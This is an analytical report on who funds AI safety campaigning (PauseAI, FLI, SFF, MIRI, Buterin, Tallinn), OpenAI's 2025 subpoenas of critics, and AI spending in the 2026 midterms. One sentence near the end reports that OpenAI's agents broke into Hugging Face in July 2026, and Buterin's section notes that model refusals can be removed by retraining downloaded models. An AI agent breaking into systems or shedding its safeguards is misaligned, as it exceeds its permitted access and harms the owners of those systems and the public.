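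Some people voted for PauseAI US because Open Philanthropy wouldn't pay for it. In the *Donation Election Discussion Thread* (2024), Jackson Wagner pointed out that a gift to a well-established charity may lead a large funder to give it less, which frees up the funder's money without doing much for the charity. PauseAI had no grant from Open Philanthropy to lose, so the full amount of a donation would add to its budget.

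This is a good reason to favour neglected groups, but a large funder may have turned a group down because it noticed a real weakness. The argument also became weaker once FLI started funding them, because FLI could decide that a group with plenty of other donors needed a smaller grant.

The average prize, about $8,500, would have paid for only ten or eleven days of work at PauseAI US. The publicity may have been worth more. One donor on Manifund increased his gift because of the group's strong showing, which he took as a sign that it had broad support as well as Colbourn's deep support.

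Elmore later said she had spent a lot of time answering demanding questions from voters. She thought the donations that followed were worth the effort, but wasn't sure the election had caused them. She did not enter in 2025, mainly for family reasons, and said the contest had not been a high enough priority to fit in.

She didn't miss out on much money. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (2025) reports that the number of voters fell to 314 and the top prize was $6,693.75, about 1.5% of PauseAI US's projected budget for the following year.

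### PauseAI's October 2026 deadline

PauseAI announced in mid-2026 that its money would run out in October. It described what it could do with three levels of funding:

- With $300,000 a year, it could keep its executive team and hold two conferences a year, but it could not grow.
- With about $1 million, it could hire more regional organisers, an operations director, a policy director and a fundraiser, and it would start chapters in Asia.
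- With about $3.5 million, it could pay for advertising, employ senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU, and give chapters about ten times as much.

These sums are modest for the field but large for supporters. The $8 million that FLI said it could spend on Protect What's Human would fund PauseAI at the lowest level for more than 26 years. About 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI each month. If a full year's applicants each gave $10 a month, they would provide $288,000 a year, slightly less than the group needs to keep operating. Most volunteers will not do that, and many already give their time.

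The deadline probably has more to do with FLI than with small donors. If PauseAI's grant came from FLI's 2025 call for organising projects, as its size and timing suggest, FLI had committed only the first year's money, and the grant would have needed renewing in the second half of 2026. PauseAI's appeal for money to survive suggests it wasn't counting on a renewal.

Miller put PauseAI UK's total cost at about £100,000 a year and said that PauseAI could pay only until the end of June 2026, after which chapters would have to raise their own money. A reader of *One Year of PauseAI UK* asked whether this left the group a month to raise £25,000, three months' costs.

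PauseAI UK raised about £13,000 from small individual donors over two months of 2026. That is £6,500 a month, or nearly 80% of its monthly costs of about £8,300. But the first months of an emergency appeal usually raise the most, because the most committed supporters give straight away. When the chapter later asked for core funding on Manifund, it had only enough money left for about three months of minimum spending.

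As of 7 October 2026, it was unclear whether PauseAI had raised enough to continue. If it hasn't, the effects will differ between countries. PauseAI France has its own payroll and members, while newer chapters depend on PauseAI for training, websites and introductions to experienced organisers. Local volunteers could still hold a protest, but running the same campaign in a dozen countries at once would be much harder.

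The timing was unfortunate for PauseAI, whose strategy is to be ready for a sudden wave of public concern. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were themselves discussing whether to slow down. PauseAI could have used that month to recruit people, but it also needed to raise money to pay its staff.

### ControlAI and The Midas Project

Two similar groups also put pressure on AI companies, but street protest is not their main activity. One of them, ControlAI, was FLI's ally in the campaign against deepfakes. It briefs politicians, proposes policies and works with YouTubers on videos about extinction risk. It shares some tactics with PauseAI, and it held a book launch party with PauseAI UK in September 2025.

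ControlAI's funding is harder to trace than PauseAI's. It is not listed among FLI's main published advocacy grants or the campaign groups that SFF backed in its 2024 and 2025 main rounds. Its approach should appeal to a wider range of donors than a march would, because a donor can pay for private briefings without being associated with a crowd. ControlAI depends much more on paid specialists than on volunteers, so it would be hard to run on gifts of a few hundred dollars.

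The Midas Project checks whether AI companies keep their promises, and says that institutions consider such adversarial work risky. SFF still recommended $31,000 for the group in 2024, but that was less than a fiftieth of what it recommended for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

The group's explanation is plausible because a foundation may also fund researchers who need a company's cooperation, or may hope to advise the company itself. A watchdog that names the company puts those relationships at risk in a way that a general call for regulation doesn't. But a small grant can also mean that a group is young or asked for little, so The Midas Project's income alone doesn't show that funders were afraid of its methods.

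The Midas Project, a watchdog, can survive on a grant that would barely pay for one of PauseAI's regional organisers. This is because a few researchers can publish a damaging report about a company, whereas a protest movement like PauseAI has to keep many volunteers organised in many places before politicians will notice them.

### Are small gifts a good base?

Small donors can give a pause group independence. None of the eleven smaller donors to PauseAI US in 2024 could have threatened its survival by leaving, and most had no other interests in the field to protect. FLI could do much more damage by withdrawing its funding, but it also wants limits on AI and has no obvious reason to soften the groups' demands.

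Donations are also evidence of support. A person who pays €10 every month is more likely to remember the issue at an election than someone who spent a few seconds signing a petition. This matters to groups that want to show politicians an organised body of voters. A thousand people giving $90 each would have been much stronger evidence than one person giving a bitcoin.

The pause groups' funding gives little evidence so far of support among the wider public. Many of their known small donors came from effective altruism, through Giving What We Can, Manifund or its forum, and that community was worried about AI long before the groups existed. The French chapter's members are a better sign of public support, if they come from outside that community. PauseAI UK raised its £13,000 partly from members of its own community, so the total may mostly reflect how committed existing supporters are.

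Raising money from individuals also takes a lot of time. In 2024 Elmore ran PauseAI US, set its strategy and was its only fundraiser. Applying to FLI takes work too, but one successful application brought in $200,000, twenty times what her eleven smaller donors gave. PauseAI wants to hire a full-time fundraiser only if it can raise about $1 million a year.

The pause groups' own crises don't give much support to the common criticism that small donations are volatile because supporters can lose interest as soon as the news moves on. PauseAI came within months of closing after receiving a grant of about half a million dollars, and its British chapter ran into trouble when PauseAI stopped paying its bills. A single funder can withdraw all its support at once, which a thousand monthly donors would be unlikely to do.

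Neither group has yet had enough small donors to show how reliable such donors are. It would be sensible to use a large grant to build that base while the money lasts, by hiring a fundraiser early and asking every new volunteer for a small monthly payment. PauseAI France is the nearest thing to a test of this approach. FLI's grant helped PauseAI advertise for a paid leader there in 2025, and by the following summer the chapter had paying members and its own staff.

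## How much say do donors have over the campaigns?

A donor can influence a campaign by attaching conditions to a gift or threatening not to give again. Vitalik Buterin can do neither with FLI. He attached no conditions to the Shiba Inu coins he gave it in 2021, and they brought in so much money that FLI hasn't needed another gift from him.

FLI keeps more control over the groups it funds. It promised the organising projects it chose in 2025 only their first year of funding, so each one has to satisfy FLI to get the rest. FLI's $200,000 would cover about five and a half months of PauseAI US's 2026 budget, which gives the group a strong reason to listen to FLI.

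A small donor can also stop giving, but this would barely affect the group's budget. The second-largest gift in PauseAI US's 2024 appeal was $5,000, enough to cover about six days of its costs at the time. Small donors would have to leave in large numbers to influence the group, though those in the effective altruism community could organise on its forum.

Tallinn's matching pledges give other donors more say over whether a group gets money than their own gifts would. At the highest rate SFF allows, a supporter who gives $100 also releases $400 from Tallinn. The group still decides how to spend the money.

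### Buterin's break with FLI

On 13 March 2026, Buterin distanced himself from FLI in a long post on X. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his account of FLI's 2021 proposal, a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing all the major existential risks, including biological, nuclear and AI risks. FLI also planned to promote peace and to help people find the truth when others try to mislead them.

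Buterin said FLI had since turned to cultural and political campaigning. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026), he relayed FLI's explanation that it now expects artificial general intelligence soon and wants regulation to come faster.

His main worry is that large, well-funded political campaigns can produce results nobody intended, including solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". He gave the example of FLI's work on biological risk, which he said mainly aims to make AI models and the machines that make DNA refuse dangerous requests. He thinks people will find ways around such safeguards, for instance by retraining a model they have downloaded.

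A campaigner who relies on these safeguards may then want to ban open-source AI, because nobody can control a model that anyone can download and change. Buterin fears the campaigner would next help one supposedly responsible company dominate the world and stop everyone else from catching up. He thinks this would turn the rest of the world against AI safety.

FLI's 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence for every company, and FLI has not called for one company to dominate. But Buterin's worry about open-source AI has some basis. Holly Elmore has protested against Meta's release of downloadable models, and FLI later funded her group. Almost all of FLI's money comes from Buterin's gift, so he has in effect helped fund a group whose founder opposes the open-source AI he wants to protect.

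Buterin's account of the change at FLI is only partly right. FLI's first programmes after the gift fit the roadmap he describes, since they covered existential risk in general and included research on nuclear war. But FLI didn't abandon those subjects. In 2024 it was still funding research on nuclear weapons and biology.

Politics took up roughly 15% of FLI's spending in 2024 if only outside tactics count, or 46% if all of its policy work does. Buterin's complaint about "political action" seems to cover lobbying as well. FLI's big advertising campaign started only a month before he posted the complaint.

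Buterin would rather fund open-source defences, such as better cybersecurity, secure hardware and systems that detect pandemics early. These protect people no matter who attacks, and building them requires no new laws. But they wouldn't stop a laboratory from building a superintelligence it couldn't control. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, wants humanity to "close the gates" on superintelligence, and it's hard to see how anyone could do that without political action.

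Buterin and FLI still agree on some things. He praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration as a good way forward because it aims to keep humans in charge and warns against concentrated power. FLI also has a grant programme on concentrated power, so some of his money may go to the problem that worries him most.

Buterin had sensible reasons for making an unrestricted gift, though the case is often used to warn donors against them. He thought dog coins were a bubble and hurried to get his out of cold (offline) storage, and negotiating detailed conditions would have taken time. He also expected FLI to raise no more than $25 million from the gift, an amount many donors would give without restrictions.

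Detailed conditions might also have done harm. Buterin gave the coins more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and a contract based on the 2021 roadmap could have stopped FLI from responding when AI began to advance much faster. Buterin may disagree with FLI's response, but a donor isn't necessarily a better judge than a charity that works on the subject every day.

A cap would have solved more of Buterin's problem. He could have told FLI to keep the first $25 million and pass anything above that to a separate fund run by other people. FLI would still have been free to spend its share as it liked, but most of the unexpected half a billion dollars would not have gone to one small group of directors. A cap is a useful precaution for anyone donating an asset whose sale value is hard to predict.

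For now, his only real means of influence is publicity. FLI named its fellowships after him, so his criticism is embarrassing, but it can't cost FLI much money because outside donors give so little.

### Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn has a different problem, because he owns shares in the industry his grantees want to restrain. Kahn (2020) reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn first became worried about superhuman AI as an early investor in DeepMind, now part of Google. He also backed OpenAI early on, and he and Dustin Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic's first big funding round.

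A successful pause could make an AI company's shares worth much less. Elmore says this conflict of interest is why Tallinn asks other people to judge grant applications. In late 2024, while waiting for SFF's feedback on her own application, she wrote that these people might favour the industry more than they realise, as she thinks most of the traditional AI safety community does.

Delegating the decisions removes only part of the conflict of interest. Tallinn doesn't have to judge a group that wants to shut Anthropic down, but he still decides how much money each recommender directs. If he preferred recommenders who were friendly to AI companies, even unintentionally, the grants would reflect that preference.

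Tallinn has answered the broader criticism, that someone worried about AI shouldn't invest in it. He describes his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, and gives three reasons for it:

- Well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing to invest would hardly slow them down.
- He gives more when he is richer.
- The world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should do well.

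The first reason is plausible, since Tallinn thinks venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start if he hadn't, perhaps at a higher valuation. But he says the founders didn't want investors' desire for profit to heavily influence their early strategy. He therefore gave them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. He admits that having safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

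The third reason has a weakness that Tallinn also admits. Anthropic was still private when he made this argument, and investors can't always sell private shares when they want to. The policy works best if AI advances fast enough to make him rich, but if it advances very quickly, he may not be able to sell his shares and donate the money in time.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, declined to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn says he also hesitated over signalling approval, and he discussed the concern with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI at about the time he invested. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused.

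SFF's grants are some evidence against Elmore's charge. If its recommenders wanted to protect the industry, they probably wouldn't have recommended more than $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, which would also stop Anthropic. Tallinn also apparently let the few recommenders behind MIRI's grant direct far more money than planned.

The $516,000 for Encode is weaker evidence. Encode has fought OpenAI in public, but Tallinn's stake is in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, so a campaign against OpenAI could help him. A better test is whether SFF funds campaigns that pressure the whole industry or Anthropic itself.

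On that test the record is mixed. MIRI did well, but PauseAI US won nothing from the 2024 main round. A few enthusiastic recommenders may explain MIRI's success, so it doesn't show that most recommenders were unbiased. Elmore may be right about some of them, but without knowing their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they favored industry or had doubts about protest or about how she runs her group.

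SFF's tables also show only part of Tallinn's giving. He has said they leave out about half, though the gap seems to have been smaller in 2024.

### How separate are FLI and SFF?

Tallinn also connects FLI and SFF, the two largest institutional funders of public campaigning in this report. He co-founded FLI, as Kahn noted. SFF has given FLI about $500,000, and FLI put $1.5 million through SFF's process in late 2023. Both funders have supported Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and HITRECORD.

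Tallinn has also said that FLI and Moskovitz follow investment policies similar to his own. If he is right about FLI, then it too profits when AI companies do well, even though it refuses donations from them. FLI still paid for PauseAI and PauseAI US, so a funder can evidently own shares in AI and support protest against it. (Moskovitz may since have changed his policy, given Coefficient's promise to donate such shares.)

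For an applicant, though, FLI and SFF are separate funders. FLI's directors control its grants, while SFF relies on recommenders who change from round to round. FLI also doesn't need Tallinn's money, because it can draw on its endowment. PauseAI US benefited from this separation when it got nothing from SFF's main round in 2024 and then won a grant from FLI.

FLI and SFF are less separate in other ways. Tallinn and FLI's other founders have worked on the same problem for more than a decade, and a mistaken idea that spread among them could affect both funders. A scandal involving Tallinn would also embarrass both. A campaign group funded by both has two sources of income but hasn't fully spread its risk.

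### Should a pause group accept anonymous gifts?

PauseAI UK has decided to accept gifts from donors whose names it knows but won't publish. Joseph Miller, its director, would prefer to make every gift public, but he says much of the money available to the group comes only on condition of anonymity, and the group urgently needs to hire.

Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone who works for an AI company may fear retaliation. Other donors may also support political candidates whom they don't want the industry's political committees to attack, or fund think tanks that would rather not be associated with protest.

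But a secret donor could also be using the group. Miller lists possibilities including an investor who wants protesters to target a competitor, a company that expects to gain from regulation, and a trader who has bet against AI shares. A foreign government might want stricter rules in Britain to help its own companies, although PauseAI UK calls for an international pause.

Miller rejects hiding donors' identities from PauseAI UK as a way to stop it doing them favours, because outsiders couldn't check that the group really didn't know who they were. The group also needs to know who its donors are to avoid taking money from people under sanctions.

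PauseAI UK asks anyone who gives more than £1,000 for a name, an email address and a country of residence, and checks for sanctions and political connections. Donors who give more than £10,000 must also explain where the money came from, whether they are acting for anyone else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI, not counting ordinary index funds. The group applies similar checks to advisers who steer other people's donations, since they can have as much influence as a donor.

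The board then decides whether to accept. A donor with a large stake in one AI company isn't automatically excluded, but the gift must be unrestricted, and the group will return it if the donor tries to influence its strategy. The board consists of Miller, PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma, the futurist David Wood and the AI alignment researcher Jonathan Bostock. PauseAI UK says Miller is the only board member it has ever paid.

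These checks should catch most donors with an obvious ulterior motive, but they rely on people who badly want the group to survive. Miller needs the money to run the group and also votes on whether to accept it. All four board members are long-standing PauseAI members, so they are unlikely to betray the cause, but they may be too lenient with a donor who offers to save the group.

The checks also can't prevent dependence on one donor. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, so one £50,000 gift would cover half its budget. That donor could influence campaigns without making any demands, because the staff would know they might lose next year's gift if they ran a campaign the donor disliked. Outsiders can at least see that PauseAI depends on FLI, but they couldn't see an anonymous donor's influence. PauseAI UK could publish the size of each large gift without naming the donor, which would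 reveal this kind of dependence and still protect most donors' anonymity.

Miller himself raises another objection, which is that PauseAI UK wants people to see a pause as common sense, and it looks bad if its own donors won't admit to supporting one. Secrecy also complicates fundraising because so few people give large sums to this cause that the group can't say who has turned it down without helping others guess who gave.

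### OpenAI's demands for donors' names

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to try to learn who funded several non-profits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. Its lawyers sent the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought to stop the restructuring.

Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena one night in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The Midas Project and its only employee, Tyler Johnston, also each received a subpoena.

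*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that by October at least seven non-profits had said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI: Encode, The Midas Project, FLI, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also subpoenaed FLI's Max Tegmark personally.

The most detailed record is *OpenAI #15*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) copied out all nine requests to Encode after OpenAI published them. He isn't neutral, because he served as an SFF recommender in the year SFF recommended money for Encode, but the text of the requests doesn't depend on his opinion of them.

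In one request, OpenAI asked Encode to identify every funder, with the amount and date of each contribution. Another covered any money from Musk or organisations connected to him, and two covered Encode's dealings with FLI, Musk, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI may have included FLI because Musk paid for FLI's first grant programme.

OpenAI also wanted everything Encode had on SB 53, a California AI safety bill that was still before the legislature when the subpoena arrived. According to Field, the company reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills. The San Francisco Foundation said OpenAI had asked it for all the information it had on OpenAI's structure and governance.

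Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it, which was a legitimate question. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary described the aim as exposing conflicts of interest. Similarly, Miller's first example of a bad donor is an investor who pays protesters to attack a competitor.

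But OpenAI could have asked that question without demanding every donor's name. Johnston said he would gladly have told the company that Musk didn't fund him, and that The Midas Project had raised less than $75,000 the year before. Kwon replied that lawyers usually start with broad requests and then negotiate. That may explain the wording, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's communications about a state law that had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit.

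OpenAI executives thought Moskovitz, as well as Musk, might be backing their critics, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Why OpenAI Is Subpoenaing AI Nonprofits*. Oliver Habryka's account suggests that Moskovitz stayed away from public campaigns to protect his reputation. If so, doing so didn't prevent OpenAI's executives from suspecting him.

A magistrate judge had already begun to limit OpenAI's search for evidence. On 29 August, the judge blocked further demands about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI and Meta's possible role in it, ruling that those questions would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

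Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk didn't fund it. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Johnston also avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. Kwon later wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed and most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered. News reports don't say what FLI, Ekō or the other groups provided.

OpenAI got what it wanted without ever seeing Encode's list of donors. It completed its restructuring in October 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, and had beaten Musk at trial by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

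The subpoenas still did some damage. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Calvin said free legal help saved Encode thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars. A group without free lawyers might decide that it is cheaper to hand over its donors' names than to fight a subpoena.

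## Did this money change the field's mix of tactics?

In 2020 hardly anyone working on AI safety was trying to put public pressure on AI companies. By 2026 FLI was buying television advertisements, PauseAI's supporters were marching through London, and AI money was helping some candidates for Congress win and others lose. The table compares the known tactics at three dates. Most of the sums are budgets or announced ceilings, and "none known" means only that the published records of funders and groups contain no examples.

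| Tactic | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 | Who paid first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letters | FLI; cost unknown | FLI's pause letter; cost unknown | FLI and laboratory staff; cost unknown | FLI |
| Paid advertising | None known | None known on a large scale | FLI; up to $8 million | FLI |
| Books and interviews for the public | MIRI, mostly for technical readers | MIRI; cost unknown | MIRI; $3.2 million for outreach | MIRI's earlier donors |
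| Constituent lobbying | None known | PauseAI volunteers; cost unknown | PauseAI US and groups FLI chose in 2025; up to $5 million over several years | Small donors |
| Lawful protest | None known | PauseAI and Holly Elmore; $138,900 from Lightspeed, plus small gifts | PauseAI groups; about $0.9 million a year, including their lobbying | Volunteers, then small donors |
| Civil disobedience | None known | None known | Stop AI; cost unknown | Unknown |
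| Election spending | None known | None known | Public First; more than $63 million | Individuals, some of them unnamed |

Unknown costs are those the groups have not published, and the pause groups don't separate lobbying costs from protest costs. MIRI's outreach figure is a projection from an appeal to donors (MIRI, 2025), and MIRI budgets much of its policy work as research.

The number of outside tactics has grown much faster than their share of the money. FLI and SFF put about $11.0 million into these tactics in 2025, with $6.8 million from FLI and $4.2 million in SFF recommendations. The thirteen funders in Manifund's table gave about $566 million that year and FLI spent another $46 million, so the $11.0 million was just under 2% of the total. Counting other donors who paid for campaigning would raise the share, but judged by its budget, AI safety still looked like a research field.

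### Did the money come before the tactic?

The money can't have created a tactic that people were already using when it arrived, though it may have kept that tactic going or expanded its use.

Protest came before the large grants. PauseAI held its first protest with volunteers in May 2023, two years before FLI's grant of about half a million dollars. Elmore relied on small gifts when she left her job, before any institution had a programme for people like her. Lightspeed's $88,900 came early enough to help her a great deal, but she had already chosen her tactic.

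FLI was already publishing open letters in 2015, when it was a small charity with a few million dollars a year. The 2021 cryptocurrency gift paid for the staff who spent months keeping the 2023 letter in the news, but FLI could have posted the letter online without that money.

Advertising is the only tactic that clearly began after the money arrived. But FLI launched Protect What's Human in February 2026, nearly five years after the gift, and FLI's first big programme after it became rich was for research. The money made a national advertising campaign possible, but FLI must have had another reason to run one.

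Constituent lobbying is a mixed case. PauseAI US already had paid staff in late 2024, a few months before FLI invited applications from people who wanted to organise voters. But most of the projects FLI chose were new, and there is no sign that trade unions or parents' groups were planning similar work on AI without a grant.

### Would someone else have paid?

By 2026, at least one group that demands a halt to AI development, MIRI, could raise money from a wide range of donors. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave it $1.8 million at the end of 2025, and SFF matched $1.6 million of that (MIRI seems to include SFF's early grant in the match). In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million.

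Moskovitz therefore supplied about 61% of the $16.3 million, and SFF about 10%. As far as MIRI's account shows, his gift was personal, so it doesn't prove that Coefficient has changed its policy. But his fortune pays for most of Coefficient's AI grants, and he has now put more into MIRI's campaign than SFF has recommended for it in its last two main rounds. His gift makes it hard to maintain that only the alternative funders would ever support a demand to stop.

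Moskovitz gave after MIRI's leaders had published a bestselling book and appeared on some of America's most popular podcasts, so his gift is limited evidence about earlier years. In 2023 MIRI had only a plan, and a year later it still didn't know whether the donors who had funded its research would pay for publicity. Without the early money, there might have been no book to impress later donors. A funder who takes the first risk can therefore make a large difference even if richer people would happily pay for the second stage.

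Other funders might also have paid for advertising. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna and Moskovitz were early donors to FLI, giving $1 million about a decade ago, and now support policy advocacy, including lobbying. Anthropic has given millions to a group that educates voters about AI. But neither these donors nor Anthropic have offered to pay for FLI's message. A company that builds frontier models might well fund advertisements for safety rules, but it would have much less reason to fund a campaign whose sponsor wants to ban superintelligence. Without FLI, there would probably still have been some advertising by late 2026, but with a milder message.

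For protest, however, the evidence suggests that other funders would not have taken FLI's place. Apart from FLI, the pause groups' only known large donor was Greg Colbourn, and in mid-2026 PauseAI warned its supporters that it could last only until October.

### MIRI's move from research to campaigning

Money can also change a field by drawing existing groups into different work. MIRI is the obvious case to check, because it used to be a research group and now campaigns for a worldwide halt.

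In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI was already scaling back. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main priorities, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the decision in a strategy update in January 2024.

Bourgon, in an account published by MIRI (2024), gives two reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public was much more receptive than MIRI had expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in *TIME* for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but he thought everything else was even less likely to.

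One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She argued that MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that over the next one to three years it would achieve more by persuading laboratory leaders and government scientists than by hoping for regulation. This is a good statement of the case for inside tactics from someone who shared MIRI's worries, and it shows that people could favor those tactics for reasons other than fear of offending a donor.

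Earlier gifts funded the move. MIRI (2024) explained in its end-of-year update that major support in 2020 and 2021 and lower spending on research had let it go without a fundraiser since 2019. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, helped by a good year in the stock market.

The largest of those gifts was in cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes an anonymous investor's donation of tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Under the donation's terms, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million starting in 2025.

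This schedule happened to suit the new strategy. About $10.6 million became available over 2023, 2024 and 2025, when MIRI spent a total of about $18 million to $20 million. One donor from 2021 could have covered more than half the cost of MIRI's first three years as a campaigning organisation. That donor can't have been paying for a campaign, because MIRI wasn't planning one in 2021.

Buterin gave MIRI ether worth about $4.4 million in the same week. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) called it a donation to the research programme. MIRI may have spent it on research, since that work continued for two more years. But a charity's money all goes into the same reserves, so the gift probably helped a second organisation move into the kind of political work that Buterin later criticised at FLI.

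Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI general support in 2019 and 2020, and 2020 was one of the two years to which MIRI attributes its reserves. The largest philanthropy may therefore have unintentionally helped finance MIRI's switch from inside to outside tactics, the best-known such switch.

SFF's 2024 main round recommended $54,000 for MIRI, about 1% of what MIRI expected to spend that year. Its large recommendation came in 2025, two years after MIRI adopted its new strategy. SFF's money helped MIRI expand, but the dates don't suggest that it led MIRI to change strategy. In 2023, MIRI needed a large reserve that its leaders could use differently when they changed their minds.

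FLI may have redirected more groups outside AI safety than within it. The Institute for Family Studies took FLI money for an AI project, and FLI's organising grants went to people who worked mainly with unions, parents or religion. Some of them would have taken up AI anyway as chatbots reached their members' homes and workplaces, but a grant of several hundred thousand dollars lets a small organisation hire people to work on a subject it would otherwise only have talked about.

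### Other causes

The release of ChatGPT explains the timing better than money does. OpenAI released it in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Within a few months, FLI had published its pause letter, Joep Meindertsma had founded PauseAI, Elmore had started organising, and MIRI was changing its strategy. FLI had been rich for almost two years by then, while Meindertsma had volunteers and MIRI had its savings. Since their finances differed so much, they were probably reacting to the same event.

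Campaign funding can pay for equipment such as megaphones, but protests also depend on what the laboratories do. Meta's release of downloadable models, for example, gave campaigners a decision to oppose.

Public opinion is a harder case because it can be both a cause and an effect. A CNBC survey found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress had passed rules, while 32% did not, according to a summary in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (October 2026). FLI and the pause groups can reasonably claim to have helped spread the idea of a pause. But much of the anger that year was about data centres and jobs, which mattered to voters who had never heard of FLI or the pause groups.

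The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain most of the new tactics. FLI had paid PauseAI, launched its advertisements and published both of its letters before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The incidents did enlarge the audience. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attached to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues after that rise.

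The same post contains the best argument that earlier campaigning still mattered. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in Congress, had reportedly become worried about extinction after reading MIRI's book, so he was ready to respond when the news broke. Soares said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but now at least six had come through one meeting to ask how much time was left. This evidence is limited, because Casar is only one congressman and the blog's writer, Zvi Mowshowitz, sympathises with MIRI and has served as an SFF recommender. Still, it is plausible that when a shock makes people look for an explanation, those who have already paid for a book and a team of speakers can offer one.

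### The money in the 2026 elections

These sums are small compared with the AI money in American elections. Two networks spent most of that money. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 and favors light federal regulation, has received $125 million, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First, which supports stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose it. Both work through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on a candidate's behalf if they act independently of the candidate.

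Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the safety network, and later raised its total to $40 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Anthropic earmarked the first $20 million for purposes other than influencing federal elections, though people often describe Anthropic's money as election funding. At least $5.5 million that the non-profit passed to its super PACs must therefore have come from other donors, whose names it doesn't have to publish.

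The networks concentrated on the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to put their combined spending there at $50.7 million. About $21.3 million of that was spent on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost 39% to 35%. The $21.3 million is nearly twice what FLI and SFF together put into all outside tactics in 2025.

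CNBC's count for the primaries was higher, at about $58 million, probably because it included other groups that favour safeguards. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, also formed to counter Leading the Future and spent more than $1 million.

After the vote on 3 November, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gave these totals:

| Network | Spending in the 2026 midterms | Candidates for Congress who won |
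|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's better record says little about its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

Public First's total of $63 million is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported before the vote that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. If Anthropic's restriction covered both of its gifts, only about $40 million was left for federal races. Filings up to 20 October fit that limit, showing $39.0 million from all the groups that wanted stronger safeguards. The $63 million may include state races, general publicity about AI, or money that arrived in the last weeks.

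FLI advertises to make viewers think about AI, whereas a super PAC advertises to make them choose a particular candidate and will use whatever subject helps. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise changed what they said about Trump to suit the voters.

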